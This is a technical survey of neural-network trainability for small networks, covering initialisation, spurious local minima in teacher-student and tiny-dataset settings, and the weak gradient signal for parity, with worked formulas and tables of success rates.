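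Hand-coded networks are still much smaller under AdderBoard's own rules, which Papailiopoulos plausibly attributes to their not having to be "discoverable by SGD" (stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the slopes from a few examples at a time). The designer of the 36-parameter network doubts that training could feasibly find its weights, though this is an informed opinion and not an experimental result. The designer's reasons are that the network's very large output scores would probably make training unstable and that hardly anyone trains in double precision.

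### Training a hand-coded design

Nobody appears to have published an attempt to train the design of a hand-coded AdderBoard record from random weights. The 10-parameter network uses two numbers to represent each token, while every trained entry in the April table uses at least three. Ganesan tried random weights only to check that the five values mattered, and did not go on to train them. It is therefore unknown how often training the five-parameter design from a random seed would succeed.

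The closest experiment is Liu's from February 2026, reported in *181-parameter transformer-like models for 10-digit addition*. The network uses short convolutions instead of attention, so it wouldn't qualify for AdderBoard. Liu first worked out a solution by hand, with around ten parameters in all. It combines three neighbouring columns with weights of 0.01, 0.1 and 1, then uses three ReLU units to extract the digit and two more to compute the carry.

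Liu expected this to be 99.5% accurate, which seems to be a rate per digit. The hand-built solution uses only the two columns to the right, so it gets a digit wrong when each of those columns adds up to 9 and a carry enters from further right. The probability of this is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.5%. Such errors would make about 3.6% of ten-digit sums wrong, too many to meet AdderBoard's threshold.

Liu found that weights with such steep ratios are hard to learn, and that ReLU units may die depending on their initial weights. The network that did learn the task had 181 parameters, in two blocks that each combined a convolution with hidden units. Liu doesn't give success rates for either size, so it's unclear how much the extra parameters helped. But the trained convolution weights in the first block were roughly in the ratio 1 : 10 : 100, the pattern Liu had worked out by hand.

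## How the starting weights decide the outcome

In *It's Hard for Neural Networks To Learn the Game of Life*, Springer and Kenyon trained 64 minimal networks in parallel on the same random boards, and three succeeded. The networks differed only in their starting weights, so those weights must have determined which ones succeeded.

### Size and sign

Software usually draws each starting weight independently from a distribution centred on zero. The common choices are a normal distribution (a bell curve, also called Gaussian) and a uniform distribution between two limits. Springer and Kenyon used a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.

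The variance of the starting weights matters because its effect compounds across layers. Suppose a unit has n inputs, each with an average square of 1, and independent weights with variance v. Its weighted sum then has variance nv. Ignoring activation functions, L such layers multiply the variance by (nv)^L. With 32 units per layer, five layers and v = 1, that factor is about 34 million, so typical values grow nearly 6,000 times. If v is much less than 1/n, the signal fades instead. Gradients pass back through the same weights, so they explode or vanish in the same way. The usual remedy is to set v to 1/n, or to 2/n for ReLU layers, because ReLU removes about half of the average square. In *Learning Fast Algorithms for Linear Transforms Using Butterfly Factorizations*, Dao, Gu and colleagues (2019) followed this rule by drawing weights with variance 1/2 for layers in which every unit has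 two inputs.

The size of the starting weights affects whether tiny networks converge, too. For *Back Propagation is Sensitive to Initial Conditions* (1990), Kolen and Pollack trained small XOR networks from starting weights of many sizes. For size settings between 2 and 4, the share of runs that failed to converge within the step limit ranged from 5% to 50%.

Training also often keeps the sign of a starting weight. A weight that moves in small steps can change sign only by passing close to zero. In *Sign Lock-In*, Sakai and Ichikawa (2026) tracked the signs of a language model's weights during training. The share of weights that had changed sign typically stayed well below the one half expected if the final signs were unrelated to the starting ones. They also found that this effect is weaker in small models trained with a constant learning rate and small batches. The Game of Life runs used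 such models and settings, so their weights may have changed sign more freely.

If a network has no spare units, a weight that starts with the wrong sign can keep training from finding the solution. *Sign-In to the Lottery* (2025) analyses a single ReLU unit with one input that has to match a target. Suppose the target is ReLU(x), the network computes a · ReLU(wx), and training starts from a = −0.5 and w = 0.5. The output is negative where it should be positive, so gradient descent raises a and, because a is negative, lowers w. Both weights shrink towards zero at the same rate. At zero, both gradients are zero, so training stalls with an output of zero for every x.

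With enough units, the starting weights may decide which solution training finds rather than whether it finds one. *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* (Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues, 2026) proves this for networks with one hidden layer that learn a linear function, one that depends only on how far the input lies along a fixed direction. Two hidden units are enough to represent it, one pointing along the direction and one against it. Four or more units allow infinitely many other exact solutions. But if the starting weights are small enough, stochastic gradient descent turns every unit until it points almost exactly along the direction or against it, depending on the starting sign of the unit's output weight.

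The starting weights also determine how much each unit contributes after training. If a unit starts with output weight a, and c is the component of its starting incoming weights in the right direction, its final contribution is roughly proportional to (|a| + c)². For example, if two units on the same side both have |a| = 1, but c is 0.8 for one and 0 for the other, the first ends up contributing about 3.2 times as much as the second.

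The proof assumes that at least a quarter of the units start with each output sign. A wide network with random signs almost always meets this condition, but a two-unit network does so only half the time.

### Starting near a known solution

The *basin of attraction* of a solution is the set of starting weights from which training ends at that solution. When researchers have built a solution by hand, they can measure its basin by adding random noise to the weights, training from there, and checking whether the network returns to a correct solution. They repeat this with more noise each time until it no longer does.

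Nye and Saxe (2018), in *Are Efficient Deep Representations Learnable?*, did this for full parity. Their hand-built network is a tree of XOR gates. The first level takes the XOR of each pair of adjacent bits, the next level takes the XOR of each pair of results, and so on until one bit remains, which is the parity of the whole string. A tree for 32 bits has 31 gates on five levels.

Nye and Saxe used logistic units with a steepened slope and trained them with Adam on batches of 1,000 random strings. With a little noise in the starting weights, the error fell to zero. With more noise it stayed large, and ordinary random starts were well outside the region from which training reached the solution. Networks for 16, 32, 64 and 128 bits behaved similarly. They plot the final error against the amount of noise but give no success rates.

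A shortage of data was probably not the main obstacle. The 32-bit networks trained on 100 million strings, only about 2% of the 4.3 billion that exist. But the 16-bit networks failed in the same way, and the same budget would show them each of the 65,536 possible 16-bit strings about 1,500 times.

Nye and Saxe then made the task easier by fixing the weights that the tree doesn't use at zero, so training had to find only the remaining weights and the biases. If each gate has two hidden units, as in the XOR network described earlier, the tree uses only 186 of the 2,046 weights in a fully connected 32-bit network of this shape. The basin became larger, but training still failed from typical random starts. It failed even though swapping the two hidden units inside any gate leaves the output unchanged, which gives 2³¹, or about two billion, equivalent solutions. The steep logistic units may have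 contributed, since their slope is almost zero unless the total input is near the middle of the curve.

### The fast Fourier transform

Nye and Saxe's second task was the discrete Fourier transform, which turns n samples of a signal into the strengths and phases of n frequencies. Each output is a weighted sum of all the inputs, so one layer of linear units can compute the transform with n² weights. The fast Fourier transform, or FFT, gets the same result in log₂ n layers, with two non-zero weights per unit. For n = 32, the FFT needs 320 non-zero weights instead of 1,024.

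Because the network is linear, Nye and Saxe could calculate its average error over all possible inputs from its outputs on just n of them, each with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. This gave them the exact loss and gradient, as if they had unlimited data. A deep linear network normally learns a solution with few zero weights, so they added a penalty on the size of the weights to push the unnecessary ones towards zero.

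Training again started from the hand-built weights plus noise. When it started close to the hand-built weights, setting the smallest trained weights to zero reduced the error, so the network had found the sparse solution. When it started further away, removing any weights after training increased the error. For networks that started from random weights, the number of weights needed also grew faster than n log n. This failure differs from the one on parity, because training missed the sparse solution, but a network with more non-zero weights than necessary can still compute the transform.

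In November 2026, OpenAI proved that the FFT is not the smallest linear circuit for this task. Each gate in such a circuit computes a weighted sum of two values already available (Maier, 2026, *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*). The FFT needs about n log n gates, but about n√(log n) are enough, up to arbitrarily small extra powers of the logarithm, and every circuit needs at least a constant times n√(log n). An earlier OpenAI result had lowered the exponent of the logarithm by only 10⁻¹³. *Faster Fourier Transform* (Cook, 2026) called that result amazing but of no practical value for now.

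Nye and Saxe's argument still holds, because it requires only a hand-built solution with about n log n weights, and the FFT is one. Training from random starts didn't find even a solution that small. Since linear circuits can be smaller still for large n, the gap between what they can do and what training found is wider than Nye and Saxe thought. But they treated n log n as the correct rate of growth, and it is now only the rate of one good solution, so the FFT can't be considered a minimal network.

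The discovery makes little difference at the sizes Nye and Saxe trained. For n = 32, log₂ n is 5 and its square root is about 2.2, so the saving would be at most a factor of about two, and the new circuits' unknown constants could easily cancel it. The new circuits can also reuse any earlier value, which Nye and Saxe's layered networks may not be able to do.

Training can find the FFT if the positions of the non-zero weights are fixed in advance to match it. Dao and colleagues did this and used Adam to learn the weights' values and a reordering of the inputs. This recovered the transform for sizes up to 1,024, with a typical error below 0.0001 per entry. At that size the network had about 4,100 adjustable numbers, while the full matrix has more than a million. However, a tuning program chose the random seed as well as the learning rate, and the reported error is the lowest it found. The experiment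 therefore shows that some random starts work, but not how often. *Efficient Identification of Butterfly Sparse Matrix Factorizations* (2021) reports that splitting off one sparse layer at a time, without gradients, works better than gradient-based training on this kind of problem.

Built-in wiring was enough for the Fourier transform but not for the parity tree. One likely reason is that each of the transform's many outputs has its own error, which shrinks as the weights improve, whereas the tree has a single output that hardly improves until most of its gates work.

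### Disturbing a successful Game of Life start

Springer and Kenyon took a set of starting weights from which the minimal network had learned the Game of Life, changed them slightly, and trained the network again. They did the same with the final weights from that run. They trained the network 128 times for each kind of change.

| Change before training again | Runs that failed |
|---|---|
| One sign flipped in the starting weights | about 20% |
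| Four to six signs flipped in the starting weights | more than 50% |
| Uniform noise of up to ±0.25 on every starting weight | about 36% |
| One sign flipped in the finished weights | about 90% |

These starts still succeeded far more often than random ones, about 95% of which fail. Many of the starts around a successful one therefore also succeed, but some very close to it fail.

The network has only 25 numbers, so there are 25 ways to flip one sign, and each would come up about five times in 128 runs. A 20% failure rate would result if flipping any of five numbers always made training fail and flipping the other 20 did no harm. Springer and Kenyon report only the total, but in some starts at least one flip that causes failure is easy to identify. If one of the two weights into the combining unit is positive, the other is negative, and the bias is zero, flipping the positive weight leaves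 the unit dead on every board.

The noise caused more failures than flipping the sign of one weight, although it moved the weights less. Flipping the sign of a typical weight from this distribution changes it by about 1.6, while noise of up to ±0.25 on all 25 weights moves them by only about 0.7 in total (the square root of the sum of the squared changes). The noise would also flip the signs of about 5% of the weights, or slightly more than one of the 25. Since it flips about as many signs but also changes the sizes of all the weights, the extra failures suggest that the outcome depends on more than the signs.

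The 90% figure is harder to interpret. Springer and Kenyon argue that flipping a sign in the finished weights is not a large change, because those weights are small. Yet they give the weights a standard deviation of −2.17, which must be a misprint because a standard deviation can't be negative. They also left out a graph for uniform noise on the finished weights because, they say, it had little effect on weights of that size. If the typical weight is in fact about 2, flipping its sign changes it by about 4, much more than any of the noise they added. The 90% figure would then come from a large change to the weights, even though the finished solution tolerates small ones.

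All of these results come from a single successful network. Ahmed and Davis repeated the experiment in 2026 with weights from their own successful runs, but too few of their minimal ReLU networks had learned the game, so they used ReLU networks of twice the width. These wider networks also failed more often when more signs were flipped. The repetition supports the general pattern but doesn't test the figures of 20%, 36% and 90% for the minimal network.

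Ahmed and Davis also tested minimal networks with other activation functions. Sign flips did the most damage to networks with SiLU, a smooth relative of ReLU, even though 15 of 16 SiLU networks had learned the game from random starts. Starting weights are as likely to be positive as negative, so flipping signs in a random start gives another random start, which should usually succeed. The damage probably came mostly from flipping signs in trained weights. A network can therefore be easy to train from random weights but hard to retrain after sign flips disturb its solution.

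### Parity of nearly all the bits

Researchers have proved that, for parities over all or nearly all of the input bits, the distribution of the starting weights can determine whether training succeeds. *Learning High-Degree Parities* (Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2024) compares Gaussian weights with Rademacher weights, each of which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The paper also writes the bits as +1 and −1, so a parity is the product of the bits it covers.

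An example with three bits shows why the distributions differ. A hidden unit with weights 1, 1 and 1 and no bias switches on when at least two of the bits are +1. Of the four inputs that do this, one has parity +1 and three have parity −1. If inputs that leave the unit off count as zero, the average parity over all eight inputs is (1 − 3)/8 = −0.25. With weights 2, 0.9 and 0.4, the first weight outweighs the other two together, so the unit switches on whenever the first bit is +1. Two of those four inputs have parity +1 and two have −1, so the average is zero. The slopes in gradient descent are averages of this kind, so the first unit gets a useful signal about parity and the second gets none.

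When all the weights are +1 or −1, changing any bit shifts the unit's total by the same amount. The total therefore gives the number of bits that disagree with their weights, and whether that number is odd or even determines the parity, up to a sign that is the same for every input. Gaussian weights have unequal sizes, so inputs with parity +1 and −1 are mixed together across the range of totals, and their contributions almost cancel. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, show that for a unit with Gaussian weights and no bias, the average square of the remainder is less than 6e^(−k/4), where k is the number of bits in the parity. For 201 bits, the remainder's typical size is then at most about 3 × 10⁻¹¹, compared with about 0.028 for ±1 weights.

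Abbe and colleagues prove that a ReLU network with one hidden layer and ±1 starting weights can learn full parity perfectly in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the number of bits, d. In one version of the proof, training changes only the output weights, and a single full gradient step is enough. The random hidden units are already sufficient, so training only has to combine their outputs. However, this takes many units, on the order of d⁴ with ReLU or d² if ReLU's output has an upper limit. Shoshani and Shamir note that d + 1 units can represent the same function, so the proof doesn't cover training a network of close to minimal size.

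The proof of failure from Gaussian weights compares two training runs. One uses the true parities as labels, and the other uses coin flips. Abbe and colleagues measure the average squared difference between the two gradients and call it the gradient alignment. They then follow the run on coin flips, which they call the junk flow, and show that the difference stays exponentially small along it. Their version of gradient descent adds a little random noise at each step, and the noise swamps so small a difference. The run on true parities is then almost indistinguishable from the run on coin flips, which can't learn anything about parity. If ε is an upper limit on the gradient alignment, T the number of steps and τ the size of the noise, then

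accuracy ≤ 1/2 + T√ε / (2τ)

Because ε shrinks exponentially with d, the network's accuracy is still at chance level after any polynomial number of steps. The result covers networks of any polynomial width and parities over at least half of the bits. Abbe and colleagues proved it only for one loss, the negative product of the output and the correct label. Shoshani and Shamir independently reached a similar conclusion for the same loss and any fixed parity over enough bits.

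Abbe and colleagues also studied intermediate distributions by adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to ±1 weights. Training provably succeeds on full parity if σ is at most a constant divided by d, and fails if σ is a large enough constant. Nobody has proved where between these bounds training starts to fail.

The experiments used 50 bits, a more common loss and a network with three hidden layers of 512, 512 and 64 units, with seven seeds for each setting. Accuracy fell as σ rose. With 50 bits, the networks learned something at σ = 0.1 and 0.2, but with more bits they did not. Rescaling gave each unit's total the same variance under every distribution, so the size of the weights can't explain the differences.

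Other discrete distributions also failed. One drew weights from −2, −1, 1 and 2, so flipping a bit shifts the total by different amounts for different bits, and inputs with opposite parities can give the same total. Another used ±1 weights but set some of them to zero. A first-layer unit with even one zero weight ignores the corresponding bit. Flipping that bit reverses the parity without changing the unit's output, so the unit has no correlation with full parity.

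## Local minima that trap small networks

Training from some starting weights fails because it reaches a spurious local minimum. The XOR network with two dead hidden units is a simple example, but such minima also exist where every unit is active and receives a gradient. They are hard to recognize in an ordinary experiment because a run that has stopped improving may instead be on a nearly flat stretch that still leads down, as often happens with parity. The clearest evidence comes from a problem in which both the solution and the loss are known exactly.

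### Teacher and student

In the *teacher-student problem*, a fixed network called the teacher generates the labels, and a second network, the student, trains to match them. Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, studied one of the simplest versions. The teacher has k hidden ReLU units with weight vectors v₁ to v_k, and the student has n units with weight vectors w₁ to w_n. Neither network has biases, and each one's output is the plain sum of its hidden units' outputs. The loss is

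loss = ½ · E[ ( Σ ReLU(wᵢ·x) − Σ ReLU(vⱼ·x) )² ]

where wᵢ·x is the weighted sum of the inputs, the first sum runs over the n student units and the other over the k teacher units. E is the average over all inputs x whose entries come independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.

A student network with at least as many units as its teacher can represent the teacher exactly if its units have the same weights as the teacher's and any spare units are set to zero. The order of the units doesn't matter, so a six-unit student can match a six-unit teacher in 720 ways.

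Data is unlimited too, because the average has an exact formula. For two units whose weight vectors have lengths |w| and |v| and meet at an angle θ,

E[ ReLU(w·x) · ReLU(v·x) ] = |w| |v| ( sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ ) / 2π

Expanding the square in the loss gives a sum of terms like this one. Safran and Shamir could therefore compute the loss and its gradient without drawing any examples. Approximation error and estimation error are both zero, so any failure must come from training.

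Safran and Shamir study teacher networks whose weight vectors all have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. Random vectors with many entries are nearly perpendicular and nearly equal in length, and Safran and Shamir prove that the local minima also exist for almost all random teachers when the number of inputs is large enough.

### How to prove that a trap exists

A training run that stops at a high loss doesn't prove that a local minimum exists there, because gradient descent gets close to a point with zero gradient but almost never reaches it exactly. Safran and Shamir used a computer-assisted proof to show that there are local minima near points where such runs stopped.

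They ran gradient descent from random weights until the gradient for every unit was no longer than 10⁻⁹. They then looked for points where the loss was clearly above zero and curved upwards in every direction. Let ε be the size of the remaining gradient, λ the smallest curvature in any direction, and B a limit on how fast the curvature can change nearby. By Taylor's theorem, moving a distance t in any direction changes the loss by at least

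−εt + λt²/2 − Bt³/6

Over a very short distance, the gradient term may outweigh the upward curvature, and the loss may fall a little. Slightly further out, the curvature term is larger. In the smallest case they found, λ was about 0.0047. If ε is 10⁻⁹, the curvature term outweighs the gradient term once t exceeds 2ε/λ, or about 4 × 10⁻⁷, and the cubic term is still negligible at that distance.

There is then a tiny sphere around the stopping point on which the loss is everywhere higher than at the centre. Because the loss is continuous, it has a lowest point in the closed ball bounded by this sphere. That point can't be on the surface, because the loss is lower at the centre, so it is inside the ball and is a local minimum. A limit on the steepness of the loss shows that it can't drop to zero within the ball, so the minimum is spurious. Ordinary computer arithmetic rounds its results, so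 Safran and Shamir computed all these limits with software that guarantees its precision.

The method proved that traps exist for n = k at every size from 6 to 20. It also found them when the student has one more unit than the teacher, for teachers with 8 units or 10 to 19 units.

In the local minimum for six units, five student units are near-copies of five teacher units, each with a weight of 0.99 in its own teacher's direction. The sixth student unit points roughly away from the remaining teacher unit, with a weight of −0.60 in that teacher's direction, and the five near-copies compensate with a weight of 0.31 each in that same direction. Turning the sixth unit to point towards the remaining teacher unit could lead to a correct solution, but every small change to the weights raises the loss.

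The student in this trap has a loss of 0.025, while always outputting the average label would give about 1.02. It therefore accounts for about 97.5% of the variation in the labels and might pass a lenient test, but it still fails by the standard of exact success.

### How often training falls into the traps

Safran and Shamir ran gradient descent 1,000 times for each pair of network sizes up to 20 units. The table gives the share of runs that ended at a verified suboptimal local minimum.

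| Teacher units k | n = k | n = k + 1 | n = k + 2 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| 8 | 12.6% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 12 | 58.5% | 0.3% | 0% |
| 15 | 80.3% | 10.1% | 0% |
| 18 | 90% | 36.9% | 0% |
| 19 | 93.4% | 49.1% | not run |
| 20 | 94% | not run | not run |

When networks have no spare units (n = k), the share of runs that get trapped rises from three in a thousand to almost all as the networks grow. Each of these networks is minimal for its teacher, so minimal networks differ in how hard they are to train. When the teacher had fewer than six units, every run with n = k seemed to reach a correct solution.

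One spare unit makes a large difference, and with two or more, no run ended in a trap. For k = 18 and n = 20, none of the 1,000 runs was trapped, which gives a Wilson interval from 0% to about 0.4%. But a single spare unit also prevented nearly all trapping up to k = 12, and then the trapped share climbed to 49% at larger k. Safran and Shamir allow that the same could happen with two spare units for teachers too large to appear in the table. Avoiding traps also took much less extra width here than in the Game of Life, where Springer and Kenyon had to triple the width of the one-step network before more than half of the runs succeeded.

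### A trap that survives at any width

Safran and Shamir conjectured that enough spare units might remove the bad minima. In October 2026, Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues showed in *Removing Spurious Minima for Planar Features by Skip Connections* that this fails for some teachers. They built a teacher with two inputs and only three hidden units, for which the loss has a bad minimum for every student with three or more hidden units.

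The teacher's weight vectors have length 1 and point at 0°, 150° and 240°. The trapped three-unit student looks like this:

| Student unit | Direction | Length | Position relative to the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 320° | 1.00 | 40° from the unit at 0° |
| B | 190° | 1.39 | 40° from the unit at 150° |
| C | 65° | 0.60 | almost opposite the unit at 240° |

Its loss, calculated from these weights, is about 0.004, or 1.7% of the loss from always outputting the average label. The existence proof follows the same plan as Safran and Shamir's but uses exact fractions, and the proof checker Lean verified it.

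To extend the trap to a wider student, Zimmermann and colleagues split unit C into several units that point the same way and share its length. In a ten-unit student, for example, eight units of length 0.076 replace it. The split doesn't change the output, but the copies can now turn apart. Here, turning them apart raises the loss, so the wider student is trapped as well. Shifting length from one copy to another leaves the loss unchanged and doesn't help the student escape. At some other local minima, turning the copies apart lowers the loss, so the split turns the minimum into a saddle point.

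The two results are compatible partly because the teachers differ. Safran and Shamir's teacher has weight vectors that are all perpendicular to each other, which is impossible for the three vectors in a plane that Zimmermann and colleagues use. Also, the zeros in the table are frequencies from random starts, while Zimmermann and colleagues prove only that a trap exists. A ten-unit student reaches that trap only if its units line up in three particular directions with the right total lengths, and the theorem gives no probability for that.

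Lining up is not unusual in itself, though. Zimmermann and colleagues also prove that, with two inputs and positive output weights, the student's units point in at most twice as many distinct directions as the teacher has units wherever the gradient is zero. This teacher has three units, so a student of any width has units pointing in at most six directions when training reaches such a point.

### Why a skip connection removes the trap

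A *linear skip connection* adds a weighted sum of the inputs, b·x, directly to the network's output, and training adjusts b along with the other weights. It helps because of a simple identity:

ReLU(z) = z + ReLU(−z)

A hidden unit that points exactly the wrong way therefore differs from the correct one only by a linear term, which b can supply. Without a skip connection, the other units have to supply it. This explains the near-copies that lean towards the missing teacher unit in Safran and Shamir's six-unit trap. Unit C in the three-unit trap also points almost exactly the wrong way.

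The loss itself splits in the same manner. ReLU(z) equals |z|/2 + z/2, a V-shaped part plus a linear part, and for Gaussian inputs the two kinds of error simply add:

loss = (loss from the V-shaped parts) + ⅛ · |Σ wᵢ − Σ vⱼ|²

In the three-unit trap, the student's weight vectors add up to (−0.35, −0.34) and the teacher's to (−0.37, −0.37), so the linear parts almost match. Nearly all the remaining error is in the V-shaped parts, but the student can't correct it by small steps without making the linear match worse. With a skip connection, b matches the linear part, so the hidden units can fit the V-shaped parts.

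Zimmermann and colleagues prove that every local minimum is then an exact solution, under several conditions. The teacher's output weights must be positive, and its weight vectors must lie in one plane. The student must be at least as wide as the teacher, and its output weights must not be negative at the minimum. For a teacher with two or more directions, they suppose that some local minimum is not an exact solution and show that the lines along which the student's and the teacher's units point would have to alternate around a circle. If the student has more units than the teacher, there aren't enough teacher lines for that. If they have the same number of units, the researchers construct a direction in which the loss curves downwards, so the point can't be a minimum.

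The theorem doesn't cover Safran and Shamir's teachers, whose six or more perpendicular vectors can't lie in a plane. Zimmermann and colleagues conjecture that the result holds without the plane condition, and the shape of the six-unit trap makes this plausible. They also point out that a particular training method isn't guaranteed to converge even if the loss has no bad minima. Training could still take impractically long on flat stretches.

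### Traps made from six data points

Real training sets are finite, and a few well-chosen examples are enough to create a trap. Świrszcz, Czarnecki and Pascanu (2016), in *Local Minima in Training of Neural Networks*, constructed several such datasets. One has six points with a single input x, and a network with two hidden ReLU units fits them perfectly:

output = ReLU(1 − 5x) − ReLU(x − 8) − 1

The same network has a spurious local minimum at

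output = ReLU(13/3 − 3x) − ReLU(x − 10) − 3

(The paper prints the wrong sign for one weight in each formula. The perfect fit works only with the sign given here.)

| x | Label | Solution | Trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 5 | 5 | 4.33 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −1.67 |
| 10 | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| 11 | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| 12 | −5 | −5 | −5 |

The trap fits the three points on the right perfectly but only fits a straight line to the three on the left. At those left-hand points, the first hidden unit is on and the other is off, and small changes to the weights don't alter this. The output there therefore stays a straight line, and since the line is already the best fit, no small change can lower the loss. The trap has its bend at x = 1.44, to the right of all three points, whereas the solution has it at x = 0.2, between two of them.

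This trap is a flat valley with a way out at one end. If the output bias rises from −3 to −5/3 and the hidden biases change to compensate, all six outputs stay the same. Once the output bias exceeds −5/3, the bend passes x = 1 and the loss can fall. Gradient descent doesn't move along the valley, because the slope along it is zero. Stochastic gradient descent, whose slope estimates are noisy, might drift to the end and escape.

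Constructing a bad local minimum for sigmoid units was much harder. Świrszcz and colleagues started from a promising arrangement of ten data points and moved the points by gradient descent until a chosen set of weights had zero gradient. At the resulting minimum, the network classifies only 40% of the points correctly. The best weights they give for comparison reach 80%, so the example proves that better weights exist but not that the network can classify all ten points correctly.

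They also measured success rates on "flattened XOR", a distorted version of XOR in which two of the four points are closer together. The table gives the share of ReLU networks that converged to a solution.

| Hidden units | XOR, gradient descent | XOR, Adam | Flattened XOR, gradient descent | Flattened XOR, Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23% | 28% | 16% | 7% |
| 3 | 47% | 52% | 33% | 34% |
| 4 | 70% | 68% | 66% | 50% |
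| 7 | 89% | 97% | 86% | 69% |

When the biases are zero, 56% of runs start without a dead unit, but the two-unit networks solved XOR in far fewer runs than that. On flattened XOR, Adam did worse than gradient descent at most widths. With sigmoid units, gradient descent solved it in 62% of runs with two hidden units and in every run with three, while Adam never solved it at either width.

These rates don't prove that the failed runs reached local minima, since Świrszcz and colleagues didn't test the final weights as Safran and Shamir did. But they noticed that a failed network was almost linear near the data, and they suspect that most of the points had ended up in one linear piece of the network's output, as in the six-point example.

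### ReLU networks that only fit straight lines

Holzmüller's master's thesis, *Convergence Analysis of Neural Networks* (2019), proved that local minima can trap almost every training run, and that extra width can make this more likely. The networks in the thesis have one input, one output and n hidden units. Unit i computes ReLU(aᵢx + bᵢ), so its output bends at x = −bᵢ/aᵢ. The biases start at zero, so every bend starts at x = 0. Until some bends reach the data, the network can fit only one straight line to the points on the left of zero and another to those on the right.

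One of Holzmüller's examples uses these six points:

| x | −3 | −2 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y | −1 | 2 | −1 | 1 | −2 | 1 |

Five hidden units can fit them exactly:

output = −1 + 3·ReLU(x + 3) − 6·ReLU(x + 2) + 4·ReLU(x + 1) − 4·ReLU(x − 1) + 6·ReLU(x − 2)

The best straight line on each side, however, is y = 0. A 16-unit network trained on these points settled close to that line and stayed there. After 20,000 steps its bends had moved only about 0.1 from zero, while the nearest data points are at x = −1 and x = 1. The loss, half the mean squared error, is exactly 1 at y = 0. Holzmüller proves that for a suitable set of six points, which a network with five or more units can fit exactly, the loss stays at 1 or above with probability tending to one as the network widens.

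Extra width hurts because it makes the lines fit faster. All n units contribute to the slopes of the two lines, so the slopes reach their best values at a rate proportional to n. Once the lines fit, the gradient is almost zero and the bends stop moving. A bend can reach a data point only if aᵢx + bᵢ changes sign there, and the closest unit starts about 1/n away from a sign change. Before the lines fit, its incoming weight moves by only about 1/n^1.5, up to constant factors, and its bias is similarly limited, so for large n it doesn't move far enough. The chance that any bend reaches the data shrinks roughly as 1/√n, so a network four times as wide has about half the chance of escaping. Holzmüller's experiments with 16 to 2,048 hidden units agreed with this rate, and stochastic gradient descent behaved similarly.

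The proof also covers leaky ReLU, so dead units can't be the explanation. More data doesn't help. *Training Two-Layer ReLU Networks with Gradient Descent is Inconsistent* (2020), a paper on the same result, uses "inconsistent" in the statistical sense, meaning that the method's error doesn't approach the best possible value as the amount of data grows.

However, the proof only applies when the best line on each side passes through the origin, or very nearly so, and no points lie close to zero. If a line has to move up or down as well as tilt, the fit takes longer, and the bends have more time to spread. The learning rate also has to shrink in proportion to 1/n. Other researchers have proved that very wide ReLU networks do reach zero loss, but their theorems assume that no two input vectors are parallel, and when a network has a single input, all input vectors are parallel. Holzmüller found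 that scaling the variances of the starting weights differently makes the trap unlikely.

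## Parity and the missing gradient signal

Training can also stall without getting trapped, because the gradient is almost the same whichever function the network is supposed to learn. The standard example is parity. A handful of hidden units can compute the parity of a few chosen bits exactly, but accuracy barely improves until training has found all of those bits.

### Why a nearly correct guess scores no better than chance

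Write each of n bits as +1 or −1, and let S be the set of bits that count. The parity of S is the product of those bits:

χ_S(x) = product of xᵢ over every i in S

The parity of a set of ±1 bits is their product, which is −1 if an odd number of them are −1, and +1 otherwise. In the *sparse parity* problem, the label is the parity of only k of a string's n bits, and the learner has to work out which ones from random strings and their labels.

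When every string is equally likely, any two different parities are uncorrelated. In their product, a bit that belongs to both sets appears twice and drops out, because its square is 1. The remaining bits, which belong to only one of the sets, are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of the others, so their product averages zero.

Suppose the relevant bits are 1, 2 and 3, and a learner guesses 1, 2 and 4. Its prediction times the label is x₃x₄, which is +1 for exactly half of all strings. So the prediction is right half the time, no more often than if all three bits were wrong.

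With 3 relevant bits among 50, there are 50 × 49 × 48 / 6 = 19,600 candidate sets. A wrong candidate agrees with each new label with probability 1/2, so after 25 examples the chance that any wrong candidate still fits them all is below 0.1%. That is almost always enough data for a program to find the correct set by checking all 19,600. But a learner that starts from one guess and tries to improve it can't tell which changes bring it closer to the correct set, because all 19,599 wrong candidates score 50%.

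Representing the answer is easy. If s is the sum of the three relevant bits, then

parity = −1 + ReLU(s + 3) − 2 · ReLU(s + 1) + 2 · ReLU(s − 1)

The sum can be −3, −1, 1 or 3, for which the formula gives −1, 1, −1 and 1 respectively. Three hidden units and an output bias are therefore enough, with zero weights on the other 47 bits.

### How little the gradient depends on the target

Because a network's output changes smoothly with its weights, the gradient might carry information about the correct parity that testing one candidate parity at a time would not reveal. *Failures of Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) calculates how large this signal can be.

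Let p be the network's output, h the target, and half the mean squared error the loss. For one weight w, let g be the rate at which the output changes with w, which is different for each input. The slope of the loss is then

slope = average of (p · g) − average of (h · g)

The average of p · g is the same for every target, so the slope depends on the target only through the other term, the correlation between h and g.

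However, g is a single function, and it can't correlate strongly with many mutually uncorrelated functions at once. The same rule holds for an arrow and a set of perpendicular axes, where the squares of the arrow's coordinates add up to at most its squared length. The squared correlations of g with all N candidate targets add up to at most the average of g². Averaged over the candidates, the squared correlation is at most 1/N of that. Adding up over all the weights gives

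variance of the gradient across targets ≤ G² / N

where G² is the sum, over all the weights, of the average of g².

For the 19,600 candidates above, the part of the gradient that depends on the target has a typical size of at most G/140. If any subset of 30 bits could be the relevant one, there are 2³⁰ candidates and the limit is G/32,768. Every two extra bits halve the limit. The bound also holds for deeper or wider networks, since a network's design affects it only through G.

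The argument extends from a single gradient to a whole training run. From the same starting weights, the first step is nearly the same for almost every target, so the next weights and gradient are too. Unless the number of steps is exponential in the number of bits, training follows almost the same path for almost all targets, and one path can't end at the right answer for all of them. To make this rigorous, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume that each gradient has a tiny error, which can hide the even smaller part that depends on the target.

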